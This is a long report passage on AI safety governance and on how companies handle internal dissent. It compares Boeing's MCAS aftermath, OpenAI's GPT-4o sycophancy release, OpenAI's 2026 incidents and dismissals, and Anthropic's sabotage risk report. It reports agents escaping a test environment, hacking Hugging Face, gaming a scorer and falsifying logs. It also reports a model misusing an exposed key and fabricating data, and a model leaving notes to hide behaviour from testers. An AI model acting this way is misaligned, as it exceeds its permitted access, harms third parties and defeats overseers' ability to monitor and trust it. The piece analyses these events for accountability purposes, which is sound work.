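Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. A company that wants the FAA to certify an airliner must now disclose safety-critical information to the agency, including the operation and failure modes of any system, such as MCAS, that can act on the flight controls without a pilot's command. Boeing had defended not sharing the coordination sheets by saying that nothing required it to, an argument it would struggle to make under the Act.

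A company that knowingly breaks this duty faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is no more than the discount Boeing could have owed Southwest on a single aircraft, so the penalty alone may not deter a manufacturer with hundreds of orders at stake. The duty requires disclosure only to the regulator, whereas AI developers must now publish some of their safety information.

The Act also makes it unlawful for a manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with employees who act for the FAA, for instance by harassing or threatening them. The FAA must approve anyone a manufacturer newly selects for this work. These rules address open pressure better than subtle pressure, where an engineer accepts a colleague's reassurance and never thinks of calling the regulator.

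An expert panel set up under the Act examined Boeing's safety culture and reported in February 2024. It found that senior managers' view of that culture did not match what other employees experienced. Staff it interviewed doubted that the reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. Many also doubted that Speak Up, the company's confidential reporting channel, would keep them anonymous. They preferred to go to their own managers, which is of little help if the manager is involved in the problem. Boeing had reorganised the supervision of its authorised representatives to make them more independent. The panel considered this an improvement but thought retaliation was still possible, particularly in decisions about pay and about who would lose work first in a downturn.

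In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA group responsible for training requirements about the conditions in which MCAS could act. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing met their conditions. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots, Mark Forkner, in a separate trial in 2022.

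In May 2024, the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing disputed this but agreed in July to plead guilty. A federal judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the plea deal in December. The department then chose not to prosecute, in return for more than $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety. In November 2025, O'Connor granted the department's request to dismiss the charge. He wrote that he disagreed with the department's view that dismissal served the public interest, but that he did not have the authority to refuse it.

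## OpenAI and GPT-4o: testers' doubts before two releases

In April 2025, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model despite testers' doubts. Unlike the Boeing engineer who approved the redesign of MCAS and never received the simulator result, the people deciding on OpenAI's release knew about the doubts. They went ahead because the quantitative results looked good, then withdrew the update within days. OpenAI had first released GPT-4o in May 2024 amid a dispute over how much time its staff had for safety tests.

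### From the test team to the board

OpenAI's safety framework when GPT-4o came out was its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). It covered four kinds of catastrophic risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting autonomously. A preparedness team rated each risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower after safeguards.

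The team reported to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from across the company. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's promise that this group would review all reports and send them to the company's leadership and board at the same time. Leadership would decide on releases, but the board could reverse its decisions, according to KION's *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models*. Simultaneous delivery was a useful protection because leadership could not filter what the board saw.

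OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this version on 15 April 2025, nine days before the update that OpenAI had to withdraw. The testers now give the advisory group a "Capabilities Report" containing their results and any observations that affect how to interpret them. If a model reaches a threshold that requires safeguards, a second report covers how well the safeguards work. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests or call for stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and appoints the group's members and chair. That person can also decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster" a release.

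The 2025 version does not repeat the promise of simultaneous delivery to the board. Instead, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports from leadership, and the board can still reverse a decision. OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024, after GPT-4o came out, with its chief executive, Sam Altman, among the leaders, according to SD Times' *OpenAI forms new Safety and Security Committee*. That September, OpenAI made the committee independent, under the computer scientist Zico Kolter and without Altman, and gave it authority to delay a release, according to the company's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Company leaders brief the committee on the evaluations for major releases. It is also supposed to hear regularly from safety staff, which matters because directors can't request a report on a problem they don't know about.

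Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI promises to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. A tester who disagrees can therefore find out that the group discounted a result. But unlike staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the tester has no right under the framework to attach an objection to the report or to receive a reasoned answer. The framework also makes no provision for a minority view within the group, where the chair makes the final decision.

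The 2025 version appears to be the latest OpenAI has published, although The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that the company was rewriting it in August 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet new legal requirements, refers readers to the 2025 document for how the company makes release decisions. It also commits OpenAI to writing down why a model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could undermine that justification. This would at least give a tester with a contrary result a written justification to compare it with.

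### The policy on raising concerns

Staff can also complain through OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, says OpenAI was the first frontier developer to publish such a policy, in October 2024. This followed criticism of agreements that stopped people from disparaging the company, and a "right to warn" letter that June from current and former employees of AI companies. OpenAI says the policy prohibits retaliation and protects employees' right to report to government agencies. Since April 2024, employees have also had the Integrity Line, a telephone and web channel for anonymous reports.

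OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), the version in force during the April 2025 release, defined AI safety concerns as violations of laws, regulations or company policies. A tester who thought a model behaved badly even though it had passed every required check would have had trouble fitting that concern into the definition. The 2025 framework is somewhat broader, since it lets any employee use the policy to raise concerns about how the company implements the framework. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) gives AI safety concerns their own heading, separate from misconduct. That suits a disagreement about evidence better, because the person raising it need not think a colleague has done anything wrong.

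### Testimony about the deployment safety board

An internal review can catch problems only in the models a company submits to it. Before the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had a deployment safety board to review models before release. Two former employees gave evidence about the board in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified under oath in a video deposition that Sam Altman had told her the legal department had determined that a new model did not need to go through the safety board. She said this was false (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). Elon Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that none was required, according to Piedmont Exedra. Murati's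 testimony is stronger evidence than Molo's claim, which he made on behalf of a litigant, but it concerns what Altman told her and does not prove that OpenAI skipped a review.

Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher, described a clearer case. According to the news site NeuronFeed, she testified that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board had evaluated the model. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, had earlier raised the incident in a letter to Altman, dating it to 2022, before GPT-4's public release. They wrote that Microsoft at first denied the test, then withdrew its denial after a former OpenAI employee disclosed it and the press took an interest. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes the deployment as one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's board to briefly dismiss Altman in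 2023.

In reply, OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor of Musk's own AI company, xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. TechCrunch reports that, under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. Both points are relevant to Musk's motives and his standing as a critic, but neither establishes whether a model was released before its review.

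### May 2024: a week before a fixed date

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported staff complaints that the company had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risk into about a week, before a launch date its leaders had already set. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners on safety.

OpenAI presented the 2023 framework as one way of meeting the voluntary safety commitments it had made that July. It wrote that it would decide when to proceed through "proactive, science-based determinations". Its tests would include versions of a model specially trained for a particular misuse, to find out how dangerous the model could be in the worst known case. In a separate summary of its practices, OpenAI said the advisory group made its recommendations before deployment.

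In a submission in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI also described giving more than 100 external red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, access to GPT-4o for several months before launch. They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. This is compatible with the staff's complaint, because the two kinds of test had different purposes. Red teamers looked for any problems they could find in snapshots from various stages of training. The evaluations under OpenAI's own framework had to establish whether the model it was about to release had crossed a danger threshold, which could not be determined from an early snapshot.

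A competent team can run a set of prepared tests in a week, but it is much less likely to have time to retrain the model for a misuse, try better prompts, or investigate a strange score. If the model scores low, the testers may not know whether it lacks the ability or they ran out of time to find it. A fixed launch date makes this worse, since a bad result in the last few days would mean cancelling a launch that the rest of the company has prepared for.

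The complaint was about the time allowed for testing, not a particular dangerous result that OpenAI had ignored. It still counts as a dissenting finding, because it contradicts the claim that the safety process was sound. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from the two statements, because they would need to know which tests the team ran, how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities, and what it would have done with another week. In September 2024, OpenAI cited GPT-4o's system card as a comprehensive account of its pre-release safety work.

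Similar complaints appeared in April 2025, when The Decoder covered reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, who led safety work at the company, defended its approach as "a good balance".

### April 2025: "slightly off"

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning too focused on pleasing users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

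OpenAI published two accounts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted that it "fell short", promised changes to its training methods and instructions, and noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), came out on 2 May and explained both the fault and the decision to launch. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) had criticised the first account as "relatively thin", but he compared the second to a good engineering report on a system failure.

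The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several *reward signals*, and adjusts the model to produce more answers like those that scored well. The signals cover qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and made other changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

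Before release, the model went through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | What it revealed about the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (prepared test sets) | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Expert testing | Long hands-on conversations, which staff called "vibe checks" | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
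| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | No specific measurement of sycophancy |
| Trial with a small group of users (A/B test) | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the model |

Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the launch tests measured it. The expert testers did not name it either, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", despite good results elsewhere. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

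### Why the number won

The launch rules explain much of this. Safety evaluations could block a release, but tests of behaviour such as deception mostly tracked progress. A tester's sense that the personality was wrong carried even less weight, because no rule defined how strong it had to be to delay a release. The user trial produced a number that seemed to counter the testers' doubts. If users liked the model, perhaps the expert testers were objecting only to its style.

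But the trial was badly suited to this question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people ask ChatGPT about a reckless plan. The old version points out the flaws and gets 60 thumbs up. The new version praises the plan and gets 80 thumbs up. The trial would record a large improvement, although all 100 people received worse advice. Such ratings were also part of the new training signal, so the trial partly tested whether the model had learned to earn them. The averages could also hide serious harm to a few vulnerable users.

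OpenAI's decision to release the model was defensible given what it knew at the time. "Slightly off" is a vague objection, even vaguer than Roger Boisjoly's warning about cold O-rings, which at least named the part and how it might fail. A company that often updates its model will nearly always have a tester who dislikes the new tone, and it cannot halt the release every time. OpenAI could also reverse this release, and it did so quickly.

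The case is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI had options besides launching or cancelling. It could have kept the old version for a few more days, asked the testers for examples, and had them check for faults it already knew were possible. Those faults included sycophancy, which staff had discussed and which OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged. The good scores were not evidence that the model was free of sycophancy, because nobody had measured it. OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users and gave no reason for urgency, so a short delay would have done little harm. It was reasonable to refuse the testers a veto, but OpenAI should have found out what they had noticed before overruling them.

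The testers' doubts therefore reached whoever made the decision, though OpenAI does not say who that was. Its account mentions no written answer to the doubts before the launch. The company did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes gave too little information. This was closer to silence than to a false safety claim, but users could not have known that some of the company's own experts had reservations.

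### The new launch rules

The Preparedness Framework would have been little help with this update because it applies to releases that might plausibly reach a threshold for severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company had also just stopped tracking persuasion as a risk under the framework, although that category had measured how well a model could change people's minds, not how readily it agreed with them.

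OpenAI changed its ordinary launch process instead. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible grounds for blocking a release. It also promised to block launches based on indirect measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Someone must now explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, which shifts the burden of proof toward those who want to launch, as Thiokol's engineers wanted.

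OpenAI also planned to give hands-on testing more weight in final decisions and, in some cases, to let volunteers test a model early and give direct feedback. These changes address the error well, but they leave much to the judgment of whoever weighs the evidence. The company did not say how strong a tester's doubt must be to stop a launch, and it did not promise testers a written reply.

OpenAI promised to tell the public about even subtle updates and to explain their known limitations. That promise would cover a doubt like the one in April 2025 only if OpenAI considers a limitation known when its testers have noticed it but cannot yet measure it.

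## OpenAI in 2026: staff warnings, the Hugging Face attack and three dismissals

The launch rules that OpenAI tightened after the GPT-4o update apply to models it is about to release. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, came mostly from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI was running the prototype in a cybersecurity test as a large number of *agents*, which carry out tasks over many steps on their own. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. By early October, the company had dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the investigation of the attack.

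### The emails

The warning became public that autumn in the New York Times story *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman. The two employees had emailed top executives, who replied that the tests needed to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures. The Times saw the messages but paraphrased them and did not name the senders.

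The fuller text in DT Next, an Indian newspaper, adds that staff had raised similar concerns for months, and that two employees said managers brushed the concerns aside or acted too slowly. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company took such reports seriously, had internal channels for them, and was strengthening security in research and testing. His quoted reply did not dispute the exchange. The Times disclosed in the story that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

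On this account, the warning reached people with the power to act, but they responded to a technical concern by citing a deadline. There may have been a technical answer, for instance that the test environment was sealed and closer monitoring would add little. Had an executive argued this, the employees could have checked the claim against what agents were doing in the tests. Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions about security, but the story does not identify the executives in the exchange.

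Staff had complained before about a different security danger. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five people who said employees had told leaders and the board, starting before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, that outsiders could easily steal the company's technology. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme "doing its job".

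### Signals from May to July

OpenAI's report on the attack, published on 26 August, contains better evidence about monitoring than the emails do. OpenAI traces the agents' behaviour to 8 May, when an agent in training received a task it could not complete without the internet and tried to get round the restriction on internet access. Within days, agents were leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and noticed forbidden internet access.

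On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and saw that the agents were using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A week later the service crashed, and responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, added restrictions and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant.

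OpenAI had some monitoring, and it worked in June, but the result didn't get from the responders to their leaders, much as the O-ring warning stopped at Level III. The on-call staff's advice to let a test of hacking ability continue was defensible if they believed that the agents had no way out. It is much harder to defend if anyone had told them what the internal team saw in May. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

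The monitoring failed during the attack. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July and linked it to the breach the next day. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on 21 July in a post that it later updated as outside advisers joined the investigation (OpenAI, 2026).

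OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test to measure the models' full abilities. That reason does not apply to monitoring, which can alert a person without changing what the model does. OpenAI's report says that its products' system-level guardrails would have recognised the incident as unsafe. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late October OpenAI added that its new monitors, run over a replay of the events, flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. A replay is easier than a live test, since everyone knows what the monitors should find. Even so, the two employees appear to have been right that closer monitoring was possible and would have helped.

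### Two reports on one attack

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Their report came out on the same day as the company's.

| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 37 pages | 91 pages |
| Period | From 8 May to the response in July | 26 June to 13 July, almost entirely from 7 July |
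| Subject | The attack, earlier signals, the response and planned repairs | What the agents did, and why |
| Control of the text | OpenAI | The investigators, but OpenAI could remove non-public information |

The lengths come from Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Most other known details of the outside investigation come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which discloses the terms of the investigation with unusual openness. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. The company had planned for two, but invited them back twice, the second time to give them fuller data after they pointed out gaps. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual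 agents at work. These included the agents' *chain of thought*, the notes a model writes as it works through a problem before acting. METR took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they were looking for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. Greenblatt's (2026) summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says that the agents had a universal cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had got their answers, but as far as the investigators know,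 OpenAI had not built that check.

The two reports emphasize different reasons why the agents chose Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that the agents inferred it might host material relevant to their tasks, including solutions. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The investigators' explanation is more worrying, because an agent that understands the scorer could mislead it on any test, while copying answers spoils only one. Some agents also researched how to falsify the record of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators assessed contained falsified entries, all on a small scale.

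That last finding weakens the evidence a little, because the transcripts were also the investigators' main source. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from the data. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their task.

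The terms also excluded the incidents in May, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. The decision on 27 June to let the test continue fell within the agreed dates, but the investigators studied the agents, not the staff. OpenAI is therefore still the only source for much of what its employees knew and when, which was also the subject of the emails.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the public report. The investigators' private report to the company had more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. In return, the investigators could say at the top whether the company had removed anything important to their conclusions without letting them describe it. They said it had not. This is a good arrangement, because readers who cannot see the withheld material at least have the word of people who have seen it.

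The investigators write that they knew a report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some judgements about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. Investigators who depend on a company's goodwill for access will always face this pressure, which is harder to guard against because it is less direct. One LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* wanted companies to give neutral investigators the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since called for investigators to be able to trace misbehaviour to the training that caused it and to judge whether the planned remedies would work. METR accepts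 that this could take weeks or months.

### Misalignment reports

A prototype that is never released may never get a system card. In September 2026, OpenAI adopted a framework for *misalignment reports*, which disclose cases of a model acting against its developers' intentions. The company said it had been publishing such cases less often than it would like and that the framework would let it publish them faster.

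The 2026 events at OpenAI began with six incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*. One model, asked a routine question about earnings in a California county, used an access key it had found exposed, without permission. When it still couldn't find the figures, it made them up and attributed them to a real source. Another agent correctly identified a set of large lakes but couldn't supply the web citation the task required, so it published its answer online and cited that. During training, GPT‑5.6 Sol repeatedly left instructions for later versions of itself on how to hide mistakes or odd behaviour from testers. Engadget also describes agents using a message board and exchanging files through public file-hosting sites.

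These are damaging disclosures for a company to make about its own products, and outsiders could not easily have discovered the lake incident. OpenAI argued that decisions about the pace of AI development should draw on "evidence that people outside the companies building frontier models can examine for themselves".

Engadget does not say what triggers a report, who decides to publish it or how soon it must appear, so readers can't tell how much to infer from a month without reports. Such a month would be mildly reassuring if OpenAI had to publish every incident of a defined kind within, say, 30 days, but not if managers choose which incidents to publish, because they may have left some out. A tester whose finding was left out would also need to know the rule to object.

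### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had got past new safeguards and onto the internet, and that a review had found other unauthorised access that nobody had noticed. It paused training of its most advanced models. On 28 September, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model, because of security concerns raised by its own researchers, according to DT Next. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) more specifically attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October.

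In this case, an unwelcome result reached the decision-maker and stopped a release. In the spring, by contrast, executives had told employees with a security concern that the tests had to keep to the schedule. By late September, however, OpenAI had admitted to the Hugging Face attack and had already paused training, so releasing a model that its researchers distrusted would have been very hard to explain. The decision was right on the evidence reported, but we can't infer from it how OpenAI would treat the same concern in calmer circumstances.

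The public also learned little about the tests. "Did not reliably stay within scope" could describe a model that strays in one run in 1,000 or one in five, and the lapses could be trivial or dangerous. Without those details, outsiders cannot compare GPT-6.1 Astra with the models that OpenAI does offer.

Withholding a model from the public also protects only against harm that customers might cause or suffer by using it. Hugging Face's attackers were running inside OpenAI, on a prototype that OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol. Not launching that prototype would not have protected Hugging Face. The two employees had complained about how OpenAI ran its tests, which a rule about launches does not cover.

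### The executive dismissed in January

OpenAI had already been accused of retaliation that year. In January 2026, it dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The product was an "adult mode", according to the Wall Street Journal's headline. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to her objections and that the reason was "sexual discrimination against a male employee". She denies this. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, an opinion piece calling for stronger legal protection, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out that almost nobody could prove the dismissal was retaliation.

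That is true, but a company also cannot easily prove to outsiders that it had a separate reason, because the evidence would be a confidential personnel file about the executive and perhaps about a colleague. The timing is a reason to ask questions, but two events within a few weeks are weak evidence that one caused the other.

### Three researchers and the Signal chats

The autumn dismissals concerned a technical disagreement about chains of thought, the notes a model writes as it reasons. Safety researchers want developers to keep these notes readable because they let people see what a model is planning. METR and Redwood could not have reconstructed the agents' motives without them. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak had led a 2025 paper on preserving chains of thought, and their co-authors included leaders from OpenAI and its main rivals. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI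 researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes what followed.

In the summer of 2026, people at AI companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them. Balesni shared it in an internal OpenAI channel that included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and by August Balesni and others had written a similar proposal. By Balesni's account, the dissent reached OpenAI's leadership without difficulty. He says that he discussed the second proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it. He then sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets.

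On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff asked Balesni, Korbak and their colleague Jasmine Wang to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. The Journal first reported the story on 1 October, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*.

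| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, including through unapproved channels | He was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation, so talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He had authorisation and never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, asked OpenAI to remove it, opened one email by mistake and reported it |

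On 8 October, the dismissed researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members, Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They said they had acted within the company's norms and had not been The Information's source. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes their fear that the company's statements had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak". They asked OpenAI to bring in outside safety evaluators as promised, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and support open discussion between its safety researchers and those elsewhere.

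OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The full statement appears in Financial Express. OpenAI also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. In a memo to staff, a research leader said the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations.

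### What each side has shown

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled or which rule they broke. Korbak says the company gave him its reason only orally, without specifying what he had said or when. All three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. The charge against Wang is especially hard to follow, because an OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. Companies often have legal reasons not to discuss former staff publicly, but these would not prevent OpenAI from writing to the three privately, as Balesni invited it to do.

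The researchers cannot prove their case either. Their published accounts agree with one another, but any messages that disappeared from their phones could have cleared or incriminated them. Korbak says disappearing messages are a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal for this work and that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

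Some evidence supports the company. The three had publicly criticised the industry's direction before their dismissal, apparently without punishment. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The company also had reason to fear leaks. NDTV reported that the Justice Department announced charges on 13 October against an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

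None of this rules out retaliation, but the public evidence does not establish it. Whichever side is right, OpenAI can be criticized for dismissing three prominent safety researchers at once without explaining what they did. Their former colleagues have to guess which conduct could get them dismissed, and the cautious choice is to stop talking to outsiders.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman with 11 sets of questions, including what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups. They asked the company to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information, and to keep its most capable models paused until there was independent oversight. According to Constantin, the lawmakers also complained that OpenAI's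 reply to an earlier inquiry from Casar, dated 31 August, left out the two employees' warnings about monitoring. They set a deadline of 13 November, but a letter from individual members cannot compel an answer.

### Talking to outside evaluators

Korbak's position shows how easily an evaluator's contact inside a company can get into trouble. The scope of METR's work at times caused friction inside OpenAI, according to the Journal. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little. OpenAI then appointed him to the team working with the investigators. In their letter, the researchers say the company was making up its policies for the investigation as it went along.

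Suppose an evaluator asks such a contact whether a set of transcripts is complete, and the contact knows that a batch from a secret model is missing. Answering "yes" would mislead the evaluator, and answering "no, there is another model" might disclose a secret. Referring the question to a manager is safest, but the manager may have an interest in the answer. An investigation works only if someone can say that data is missing without risking their job. METR and Redwood found gaps in their data, and OpenAI filled them.

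The letter therefore makes a modest request that OpenAI set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A usable rule would name the approved channels and require a record of what passes through them, which would protect both the company's secrets and an employee accused of leaking them. It would also list what is off limits, as Anthropic's recent agreement with METR does for some categories, such as model architectures. The rule should let a contact tell evaluators that something is missing even when its content is secret, and it should require the company to put any accusation of a breach in writing.

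Such a rule could not settle how much a company should disclose. Evaluators would still depend on the company for access, and the company could still remove their findings from the published version. In October, OpenAI announced a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood had assessed its safety systems from inside the company. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

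## Anthropic: risk reports published with their reviewers' disagreements

In October 2025, Anthropic published a risk report on its model Claude Opus 4 together with two critical reviews, one by its own stress-testing team and one by METR. Both reviews accepted the report's main conclusion but disputed parts of its argument. Anthropic published these disagreements by choice, whereas the FDA publishes its reviewers' disagreements about new drugs because the law requires it.

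*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise as practice. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, would require a similar document once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic had determined that Opus 4 could not, so no decision depended on the report. This made it easier to be candid, since even a serious objection would not have delayed a launch.

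### The argument about Opus 4

Anthropic (2025) used "sabotage risk" to mean the risk that a model, acting on its own and against its developers' intentions, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The report rated this risk for Opus 4 as "very low, but not completely negligible". It gave no probability because its authors did not think they understood the dangers well enough to agree on one.

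They relied on three general claims about the model:

1. It is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of work without supervision.
2. On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

For the claim about hiding, Anthropic used a test called SHADE-Arena, in which a model must complete an ordinary task and a secret harmful one without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 could write out its reasoning at length, it could not stop mentioning the secret task. In another test, Opus 4 was told to do machine-learning research badly on purpose. It generally either sabotaged the work so obviously that a monitor would catch it, or did the work adequately. The authors were not confident that they had elicited the model's best performance on these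 tests.

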